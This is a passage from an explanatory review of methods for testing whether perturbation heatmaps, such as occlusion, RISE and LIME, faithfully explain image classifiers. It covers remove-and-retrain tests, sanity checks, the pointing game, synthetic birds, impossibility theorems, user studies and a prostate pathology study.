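A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Replacing randomly chosen pixels shows most clearly why retraining is needed. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed because it had never been trained on images like these.

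Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradient maps, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than removing pixels at random. An edge detector that never uses the network did at least as well as all three methods. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image, then VarGrad takes the variance of the results and SmoothGrad-Squared takes the average of their squares. Simply averaging the noisy gradients, which people often like because the maps look cleaner, didn't help.

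Hooker and colleagues did not test any perturbation methods. The amount of computation alone would be a serious obstacle. ROAR needs a map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and at 8,000 forward passes per map, RISE would need about ten billion passes before the first retraining could begin. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since the study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

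Results for perturbation methods come from smaller experiments. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The fixed-area masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi were among the best methods, level with Grad-CAM, but with integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *GANMEX* (2020) used ROAR to test maps that explain why a network chose one class over another, and occlusion with generated content as the replacement did best overall. So perturbation methods can do well on a test that doesn't depend on how the original network reacts to odd images, though two experiments with different versions of the method are limited evidence.

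### What retraining measures instead

ROAR introduces a new problem because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. For example, a faithful map for the polar bear classifier that relied on snow would mark the snow. ROAR then removes the snow and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the bears by their shape. The new network's accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly marked the bears would score no better, since the new network could then use the snow.

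Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all copies of redundant information are gone. They measure it at several levels of removal, hoping a sudden drop will reveal such cases. This helps when the removal eventually reaches the last copy, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

Their own demonstration of ROAR has the same difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important, which is the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12 features, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the four informative features. But all 16 features contained the same strong source of noise, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate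 the noise and subtract it, and removing them disrupted that calculation. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features carried no information about the label, but a map of what this model relied on should not have ranked them as irrelevant.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe a more practical flaw, which is that ROAR favours blurry maps. They first compared two ways of removing pixels that have nothing to do with any network. One removes scattered pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On a collection of bird photographs, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

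| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The rectangle does far more damage because a network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a missing head. A map that marks compact areas therefore has an advantage over one that marks scattered dots, even if both are equally uninformative about the network.

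Song and colleagues then slightly blurred maps from various methods. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. It still lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Among the unblurred maps, mask roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

This matters for perturbation methods because patches and smooth masks naturally produce compact bright areas. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, the fixed-area masks and Grad-CAM came out slightly ahead of the paper's own method. The paper suggests that this may have been because their maps were smoother, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap.

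Retraining also lets a new network learn from the shapes of the removed areas. If maps for "bicycle" always mark two wheels, every altered bicycle photograph has two round grey areas, which are enough to identify the class. Accuracy then stays high although the wheels are gone. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD (remove and debias) to address it. ROAD estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the outline of the removed area is hard to detect. The altered images are also ordinary enough to test on the original network, which saves the computation needed for retraining and avoids testing a different network.

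These are improvements, but ROAD is still circular, though less so than the deletion test, because it favours methods that fill gaps in a similar way to its own. It also still favours blurry maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend publishing a map's roughness next to its score, so that readers can tell how much of a method's lead might come from smoothness.

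### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. The software makes a map, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers, and makes a second map for the same photograph and class. A faithful map must change, because the altered network no longer computes the same thing. A second version of the test compares the original map with one from a network that had nothing meaningful to learn because its training labels were shuffled.

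Adebayo and colleagues introduced these sanity checks in 2018. Their main finding, as Poolpol and colleagues summarise it, was that some methods can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels. An edge detector is an extreme example. Many people would accept its outline of a dog as an explanation, but the outline does not depend on the network. In the removal test ROAR, an edge detector did at least as well as three gradient-based methods, so a sanity check can expose a fault that a removal test misses.

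Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A map that changed at random whenever a weight changed would pass, although it would be useless. The result also depends on how the two maps are compared. Two maps with the same bright centre may look alike even if the network produced them for unrelated reasons. Klotz and colleagues examined ten measures of map quality on three collections of aerial and satellite images, and those based on randomisation were among the most stable. That stability is useful for comparing methods, but these measures still check only the minimal requirement that a map change when the network's weights do.

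Perturbation methods should pass the check easily, since every value on their maps comes from the network's output. With random weights, there is no particular reason for hiding the dog's head to lower the dog score. But software often stretches each map to the full range of colours, so tiny, meaningless changes in a random network's scores can produce a map as vivid as the original. The two LIME maps also share an outline, because LIME's superpixels depend only on the photograph and stay the same when the weights change.

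### Correlating the map with changes in the score

Deletion checks a map's order but ignores its values. Faithfulness correlation uses the values as well. The software picks a random set of pixels, adds up their importance on the map, replaces them, and records how far the score falls. After many repetitions, it calculates

FC = correlation between [sum of map values in S] and [f(x) − f(x with S replaced)],

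where S is the random set and f is the class score. A value of 1 means that the map's totals rise and fall exactly in line with the effects on the score, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Like deletion, the test depends on what replaces the pixels. It also assumes that the importance of a set is the sum of its parts, which fails for the photograph of two dogs.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, one of the broadest comparisons so far. They tested 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50, and the others were vision transformers or related designs. Not every method could run on every network.

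The average correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. To see whether some methods were consistently better, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that worked on all eight networks and tested whether the rankings agreed. They found no significant agreement (p = 0.57): random rankings would agree at least this well more than half of the time. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the highest average of all on one network and a negative average on another.

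The 13 methods may still differ in faithfulness. Each repetition replaced 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, which may hardly affect the score. To save time, the study also used only 20 repetitions per photograph. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically vary by about 0.23 from one sample to the next. The study found a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between photographs, which is what one would expect if the measure reflected little except chance. Replacing more pixels at a time or running more repetitions might separate the methods, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used.

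A second measure in the same study, the faithfulness estimate, replaces larger groups of pixels step by step. Averaged over the eight networks, the plain gradient map scored highest at 0.14, followed by RISE at 0.11 and occlusion at 0.08, while LIME was lowest at −0.07. VarGrad averaged −0.04, although it had been clearly among the best methods under ROAR, where the plain gradient had done worse than random. The differences in the faithfulness estimate were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they are no reason to prefer the plain gradient. Still, a paper could easily support opposite recommendations by choosing one test or the other.

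The study also tested stability by measuring how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. RISE had the best average rank on this test, and LIME was among the worst. Stability is useful, but even a map that was the same for every photograph would be perfectly stable. RISE also spread importance more evenly over the image than any other method that ran on all the networks, and a nearly flat map has little room to change.

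### The pointing game

The pointing game avoids altered images by using human annotations. For each photograph, the software finds the single most important pixel on the map. If the pixel lies inside the rectangle that someone has drawn around the object, it counts as a hit, and the result is the share of hits:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

The pointing game measures localisation, so a map that faithfully marks the snow for the polar bear classifier should count as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues reported pointing results for comparison with earlier work, but warned that the results might not reflect what causes a network's decisions. On one collection of photographs, RISE scored 87% for VGG16, higher than all the gradient-based and activation-based methods in the comparison, but it scored slightly lower than class activation maps for ResNet50.

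Rectangles also make the pointing game too easy. Objects in standard image collections tend to be large and central, and a rectangle around a horse includes the background between its legs and around its neck. In the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the rectangle covered 59% of the image on average, and a randomly placed point was a hit about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks, but this shows only that its brightest pixel always fell within a large central area. For the polar bear classifier, even a map that correctly marked the snow could score a hit, because a rectangle around a bear contains some snow.

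A stricter version replaces the rectangle with the object's exact outline, and counts the whole map instead of one pixel:

score = sum of map values inside the outline / sum of all map values.

A flat map scores 0.18 on the same photographs, since the objects cover 18% of the image on average. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had previously scored perfectly, it now scored 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. No method exceeded 0.60 on any of the eight networks, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of them. The rectangles had therefore made the maps look far more precise than they were, and made Grad-CAM look better than the other methods.

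Nishankar and colleagues did not calculate the stricter score for perturbation methods because of the cost, so only their results with rectangles are available:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Standard vision transformer | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM did worse than a random point on EfficientViT, which uses a simplified form of attention that mixes information from the whole image. Grad-CAM's stricter score on this network was also low, at 0.27, so the rectangles did not cause the failure. Perturbation methods, which do not use the network's internal grids, did not fail this way. Their scores still depended on the network, however, and occlusion scored only 0.66 on one of the other transformers. Across all eight networks, the rankings of the methods had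 an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on ResNet-50, the network used in many older comparisons, is a poor guide to its success on a transformer.

### Pictures with a known cause

The most direct way to deal with the lack of known correct answers is to build images that have them. FunnyBirds, published by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth in 2023, is a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Each of its 50 classes is a particular combination of parts. Because a computer draws the scene, it can leave out a wing and show the background behind it, without leaving a grey patch or needing inpainting. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the network.

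A part's importance is then how much the score falls when the computer leaves that part out. A tester can calculate this for every part and compare the results with a map. The fall in score reflects what the trained network responds to, including any shortcuts it has learned. Knowing how the classes were defined would not be enough, since a network might distinguish two kinds of bird by the beak alone even if their wings also differ.

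Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the idea to tables, time series and black-and-white silhouettes of the same birds. Without colour, some classes became indistinguishable, which left 47. They adapted a ResNet50 to recognise the silhouettes and compared six kinds of map with the measured importance of the parts. Two of their measures were overlap, which is 1 if the map distributes importance exactly as the measured values do, and separation, which is 0.5 if the map distinguishes important from unimportant places no better than chance:

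| Method | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |

DeepLIFT, like the two methods above it in the table, passes information backwards through the network. None of the six methods closely matched the measured importance. LIME and KernelSHAP were good at separating the bird from the empty background but poor at dividing importance among the bird's parts. Separating the bird from the background was unusually easy for them because a silhouette has a sharp outline and their superpixels follow edges. The differences in overlap are small compared with the variation between images, so the table does not show which method is best.

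The perturbation methods also had little computing time. RISE used 600 masks that each left only about a tenth of the image visible, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had used 8,000 masks that each left half visible. KernelSHAP used 25 altered images. Some of the errors may therefore come from too few samples, and a developer could reduce those by using more samples, which would take longer.

Even this test depends on a choice about how to define importance. It measures a part's importance by how much the network's score falls when only that part is removed. Occlusion with a patch in the shape of the part measures the same thing, so it would get a perfect result by definition. Like occlusion, the test therefore misses the importance of repeated evidence. If either the beak or the tail is enough for a network to recognise a bird, both have a measured importance of zero, and the test would mark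 a Shapley map wrong for treating them as important.

Synthetic images can show whether a method fails even when odd images cannot explain the failure. If a map gives high importance to a wing whose removal leaves the score unchanged, the tester can trace the error to the method, its settings or its definition of importance. Good results are harder to generalize to photographs, because real objects have no clean joints, their backgrounds often contain evidence, and most classifiers have never been trained on animals with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement for it.

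Planting a shortcut in real photographs gives a tester some idea of which pixels should matter to a classifier. Birchfield's experiment put a white square in the corner of the training images, and comparison with a network trained without the square gave good reason to expect that corner to be important. A developer can do the same with the kind of photographs a classifier will be used on, and check whether the chosen method highlights the square. The test covers only the planted shortcut, and the correct importance of the rest of each photograph remains unknown.

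## What does a map show about the classifier, and what does it leave out?

Each value on a perturbation map is the amount by which one network's score for one class changes when one region of one photograph is replaced in a particular way. With random masks, the value is an average over many such changes. Any broader conclusion is the reader's inference, even when the map is faithful.

Covert and colleagues trace the idea behind these methods to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". If two situations differ in only one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance contributed to the difference. Hiding a region of a photograph creates such a pair. The comparison is sound, but its result depends on everything that stayed the same, including the rest of the photograph.

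### The black sheep and the bird

In the RISE photograph described earlier, ResNet50 detected a cow among several sheep, and the map for "cow" marked a black sheep. The map shows that the cow score was higher, on average, in the masked versions that left the black sheep visible. This traces the mistake to that animal rather than to the surroundings.

The map doesn't show why the black sheep raised the cow score. Petsiuk and colleagues guess that the training data contained few black sheep, which would make the colour responsible, but the animal's posture or fleece texture could have the same effect. A developer could test the colour by recolouring the sheep white in the image and running the network again. If the cow score stayed high, colour would not be the main reason. To check whether black sheep were scarce, the developer would have to count them in the training photographs.

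Another of their photographs shows two birds, and the same network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%. The map for "person" marks mainly the bird on the left. The two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so this version of the network must score each class separately instead of dividing one total among them. The same feathers can then be strong evidence for both classes. A reader who saw only the map for "bird" would not know that the left bird also raised the score for "person".

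### Either patch or both

Two invented classifiers show how much a map's values depend on the method. Each gives a score of 1 or 0 based only on two patches of the photograph, A and B. The first gives a 1 if either patch is intact, and the second gives a 1 only if both are.

| Visible patches | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
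| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first classifier behaves like the one that scored the photograph of two dogs. Hiding either patch alone doesn't change its score, so the sliding-patch method gives both patches 0. With the second classifier, hiding either patch reduces the score to zero, so each patch gets 1.

Shapley values give each patch one half with both classifiers. When either patch is enough, as with the first classifier, the patch added first raises the output by 1. When both are needed, as with the second, the patch added last does. Each patch comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its average contribution is one half in both cases.

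If RISE leaves each patch visible half the time, A scores 1 with the first classifier, since A alone is enough, and 0.5 with the second, because B has to be visible too. An irrelevant patch scores the average over all four combinations of A and B, which is 0.75 for the first classifier and 0.25 for the second.

| Method | Either is enough: A and B | Either is enough: irrelevant patch | Both needed: A and B | Both needed: irrelevant patch |
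|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three methods measure the same two classifiers correctly. The sliding patch distinguishes them, but its values add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, although the score is 1 in both. Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases but can't distinguish the classifiers. RISE seems to distinguish them, but A and B exceed the irrelevant patch by 0.25 in both cases, so the two maps look identical if the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest.

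A zero on an occlusion map means only that the rest of the photograph was enough for the classifier without that region. Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark that appears in two corners of a photograph. Covering one copy leaves the score unchanged because the other is still visible, so the map shows zero at both, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the watermark has no effect. A high value can also mislead, because a region the classifier needs may not be enough by itself. If the classifier needs both of two regions, A and B, covering A lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the map gives A the full value of 1, yet a photograph showing only A scores 0.

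Redundancy and interaction can also occur together. For example, a network might recognise a dog only when the muzzle and at least one eye are visible. The sliding patch gives the muzzle a score of 1 and each eye 0. Shapley values give the muzzle two thirds and each eye one sixth, which at least shows that the eyes matter, but a reader couldn't work out the rule from either set of scores.

One more forward pass can settle the question for a chosen pair of patches. With the rest of the photograph visible, calculate

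I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither),

where v is the score with the named patches visible. The result is −1 if either patch is enough, +1 if both are needed, and 0 if each adds its own share independently. The sliding patch has already measured the first three terms, so only the run with both patches hidden is missing. Testing all pairs takes 120 extra runs with 16 patches and 1,176 with 49. Even then, the test can miss larger groups. If any one of three patches is enough, hiding two of them changes nothing, and I is zero for every pair.

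### Where, but not what

A map can mark a dog's ear as important without showing whether the network responded to its pointed shape, its colour or the texture of its fur, because a grey square over the ear hides all three at once. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, write that such a map shows "where" to look but not "what" in that place drives the decision. *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (2025) makes a similar criticism for tissue slides, calling such maps "one-dimensional information".

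This limitation comes from hiding the region, and other perturbations can reduce it. Changing the ear's colour while keeping its outline tests the effect of colour, and rounding off its tip tests the effect of shape. But these tests require someone to guess which features might matter, while sliding a patch across a photograph does not.

Generalizing from one photograph to a rule about the classifier is just as uncertain. Stefani and colleagues give a formula for a global explanation that averages many maps pixel by pixel. This works when the same things appear in the same places, as in chest X-rays or aligned portraits. In ordinary photographs of dogs, the ears are in a different place each time, so the average is likely to be a blur in the middle. An alternative is to sort the marked regions by what they contain and count how often each kind occurs.

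Saturated scores, which can hide important evidence on a map of probabilities, are a further gap. Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network*, dealt with this in a network that detects prostate cancer by calculating each value from raw scores:

value = 2σ(f(P) − f(P with a square hidden)) − 1, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Here P is a piece of the tissue image and f is the raw score for cancer. If hiding a square lowers the raw score from 10 to 6, the probability of cancer falls by only 0.002, but the formula gives 0.96, so the evidence is visible on the map. But the formula also saturates for large falls in the raw score. A fall of 8 gives 0.999, so the map barely distinguishes it from a fall of 4.

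People who ask why a classifier chose a class usually have a rival class in mind. "Why cow?" and "why cow rather than sheep?" can have different answers for the same photograph. With raw scores, the map for the second question shows how much the difference z_cow − z_sheep falls when each region is covered. Suppose covering some grass lowers both scores by 1, and covering the black fleece lowers the cow score by 3 and raises the sheep score by 1. The grass gets a value of 1 on the map for "cow" but 0 on the comparison map, where the fleece gets 4. The comparison map needs no further runs of the classifier. If a caption names only one class, readers can't tell which of the two maps they are seeing.

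### Responses of the same size with different meanings

The size of a response can also hide what kind of response it was. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, starts with two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background. The method reveals both versions step by step from a common starting point, such as a blurred image, and records the difference between their scores at each step:

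r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t)),

where q is the score and x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions. The difference between the complete images, d, determines how to read the earlier ones. If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, ignoring its sign, then differences in the same direction as d count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If d is below the threshold, the factor hardly matters in the complete image, and all the differences count as fragility. The three amounts add up exactly to the total response.

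Take two invented pairs of images, each revealed in four steps, with a threshold of 0.02:

| | Differences at the four steps | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | −0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second pair | −0.30, 0.50, 0.39, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The network's first response mostly leads towards a real effect of the background, but the second occurs only while the images are partly hidden. A method that averages response size over partly hidden images would treat the two pairs as equal.

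Lei You tested the distinction with 72 networks on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes whose backgrounds can be swapped without changing the main object. The test compared cases whose total responses were within 5% of each other but whose behaviour differed. In one kind of behaviour, a random background disrupted the prediction. In another, the network switched to the new background's class. In the third, changing the background had almost no effect, but damaging it in other ways did. In 96.4% of the 8,289 comparisons, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour the network had shown, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

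The second figure is close to a third, the rate expected from guessing among three possibilities. A single total contains no information about which of the three is present, so the large gap is unsurprising. A broader analysis compared cases within narrow ranges of the total and found a smaller advantage. DECAF scored 0.677 and the total response 0.517, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

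The simplest measurement, the size of d alone, was the best at detecting whether a network relies on the background. It scored 0.960 on the same scale, ahead of evidence at 0.930. This is unsurprising, because the test defined reliance by what happens when the background changes in the complete image. A developer who suspects that a network relies on the background can swap the background and look at the score.

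The result most relevant to heatmaps is that revealing the images region by region, instead of gradually sharpening them as a whole, raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Much of a network's response to an image with some regions hidden may therefore have little to do with its answer for the complete photograph. DECAF doesn't identify what causes these responses, and its three amounts depend on the chosen score, pair of images, order of revealing and threshold.

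### A proof about Shapley maps

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some maps can't reliably answer a natural question, namely how the score would respond if a feature changed somewhat. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its values add up to the score minus the average score on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
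- It is linear if, whenever a network simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have on its own.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the features must be able to vary continuously around their present values, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the possible networks must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both conditions mild, and reasonably large neural networks typically meet them.

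Suppose three networks each take one input, the brightness of a pixel, and all give a score of 0.20 when the pixel is black (0) and 0.70 at its current brightness of 0.8. Near 0.8, the first network's score rises with brightness, the second's falls and the third's stays flat. With black as the baseline, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 in all three networks. The 0.50 alone doesn't show whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

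The general theorem says that for any two behaviours near the present input, and any rule for telling them apart from the map,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is measured on the network for which it is lowest. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the map can guarantee a better combination. The proof works because, for any value on the map and any behaviour near the input, some network has both that value and that behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single features to groups, so it still applies when an image is divided into regions.

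Among perturbation methods, the theorems cover Shapley values, including KernelSHAP's estimates of them. They also cover integrated gradients, which is not a perturbation method in the sense used here. They don't cover the sliding patch, because its values needn't add up to a particular total, as the totals of 0 and 2 for the invented classifiers show. They also don't cover RISE, LIME's usual weights or optimised masks, which are not complete either. Being outside the theorems doesn't guarantee that a method is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has established mathematically when methods such as RISE and learned masks can be trusted.

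The theorem describes the worst case, and maps might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on three sets of small images and tested whether maps could predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. All five methods tested, including Shapley values and LIME, did about as well as guessing. But single pixels are a hard case, and the result is little evidence of whether an occlusion map correctly predicts the effect of covering a whole eye.

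They recommend stating the question precisely and testing it directly on the network. For example, they ask whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the network's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect with a probability of over 90% and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions. Replacing a whole region once takes far less computation, but it shows only the effect of that replacement.

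### Do people judge a classifier better with a map?

Careful readers could in principle avoid all these mistakes. In 2021 and 2022, several groups ran experiments with the networks of that time to test whether maps help people in practice.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 online workers to test whether heatmaps helped people predict a network's answers. Each participant saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this cycle three times. Because the test images came without heatmaps, participants could succeed only if they had learned something general about the network.

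There were three tasks. One used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, as in the earlier LIME experiment. The second used a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for laypeople to tell apart, and the third an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half of the network's answers were wrong, so that knowing the right answer would not help. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the following shares of answers correctly:

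| What participants saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| A map that ignores the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Sliding patch | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad (average of noisy gradients) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

On huskies and wolves, all three kinds of map in the lower rows helped significantly. On the leaves, SmoothGrad and two other gradient-based methods helped significantly, but the sliding patch did not. No method helped on the foxes. The maps were thus most useful when the location of the highlighted pixels almost gave away the rule. A viewer who sees a bright patch on the snow can guess what the network is using, but learns little from one on a fox's face about how that face differs from another fox's.

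Colin and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the maps helped. This correlation covers only three tasks, but it fits the distinction between "where" and "what" well. The deletion score did not predict usefulness, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. A method can therefore get the best faithfulness scores without helping anyone understand a network.

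*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested a different skill, recognising when a network is wrong. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, covered two kinds of heatmap, neither made by perturbation, and two kinds of explanation that compare parts of the image with training examples. In one task, participants saw a prediction for a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

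In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible classes, without the names, and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give. BagNet makes its own heatmaps and always predicts the class whose heatmap is most activated, yet participants identified its prediction in only about half of the cases where it was correct and 30% where it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that maps for rival classes look too alike, which is a practical reason to show the difference between two classes in one map.

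The researchers interpret the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence for what one has just heard. But the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the maps increased participants' trust in the network. Most participants knew little about machine learning. Few people can tell similar birds apart, and a bird expert might have used the maps differently.

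### Cues that nobody suspects

Heatmaps are often recommended for finding shortcuts, so it matters whether they reveal one that the user isn't already looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images in which one class contained an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images from other classes made the network switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They compared these with normal networks, which switched less than 10% of the time.

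Gradient-based maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the tester knew what to look for and used images that contained them. They were less effective at revealing the blurred background. On images without the cue, maps from the two kinds of network were too similar to give a reliable warning. The maps also gave false alarms, marking a cue that the network did not rely on.

In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some were warned in advance about possible cues. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants recognise the faulty networks. SmoothGrad maps didn't help the warned participants either. The only method that helped them measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

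The tests did not include occlusion, but it should produce fewer false alarms, because covering a tag the network ignores should barely change the score unless the covering patch itself affects it. The other problems remain. A perturbation map can't mark a tag that isn't in the photograph. It can also miss a blurred background, because covering one part leaves the blur visible everywhere else, much as covering one patch leaves the other visible to the classifier that needs only one of them.

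*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general verdict, that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation in this setting. Even if a map contains the information, a person still has to notice and understand it. The safer procedure for a developer is to collect photographs from different sources, look at maps for the ones the network gets wrong, and test any suspected cue by changing it.

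### What pathologists learned from a prostate network

Experts can sometimes identify the features in a highlighted region, which the map itself leaves out. Gallo and colleagues used occlusion to compare a network's evidence for prostate cancer with the features that pathologists use. The network examined pieces of tissue images, each 512 pixels wide, and estimated whether the centre of each piece contained cancer. The researchers covered squares of 55 by 55 pixels in each piece, moving in steps of 25 pixels, then averaged the overlapping results into a map of the whole slide.

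Researchers sampled 646 points with strong values for or against cancer from the maps of 87 test slides, taking at most 20 from any slide. They grouped the points by the pattern of tissue around each one. Four patterns counted towards cancer, such as a single chain of nuclei, and three counted against it, such as a double chain. Healthy glands have two layers of cells and many cancerous ones have only one, so these patterns correspond to something a pathologist would look for.

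| Pattern at the sampled point | Number of points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Towards cancer, inside cancerous tissue | 253 | 39.1% |
| Towards cancer, outside cancerous tissue | 107 | 16.5% |
| Against cancer, outside cancerous tissue | 273 | 42.2% |
| Against cancer, inside cancerous tissue | 0 | 0% |
| Unclear | 13 | 2.0% |

The second row was the most informative. For instance, the maps marked small blood vessels, which can look like the small glands of a tumour, as evidence for cancer. A developer could respond by adding more such vessels to the training data. The maps also helped explain a missed cancer. They correctly marked small islands of tumour, but the evidence against cancer from the surrounding tissue seemed to outweigh them.

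Gallo and colleagues found 14 of the 23 features on the pathologists' list in the maps, three of them only indirectly. Some of the others were too fine for the resolution of the images. The network also seemed to rely less on the arrangement of whole glands than an experienced pathologist would, but the method may partly explain this. A 55-pixel square covers a patch of tissue only about 26 micrometres wide, so it can't hide a large arrangement at once.

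The small share of unclear points is less impressive because Gallo and colleagues had derived the seven patterns from the maps. Some of the patterns are also common in any tissue. Classifying random points the same way would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Where a marked point contains a single chain of nuclei, the network may have responded to the colour of the nuclei rather than to the chain.

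The pathology study shows that experts can use occlusion to describe a network's evidence in their own terms and find specific weaknesses, given many slides, a fixed procedure, and both positive and negative cases. Participants in the online studies had only a few minutes and a handful of pictures. The pathology study didn't measure whether the maps improve pathologists' diagnoses.

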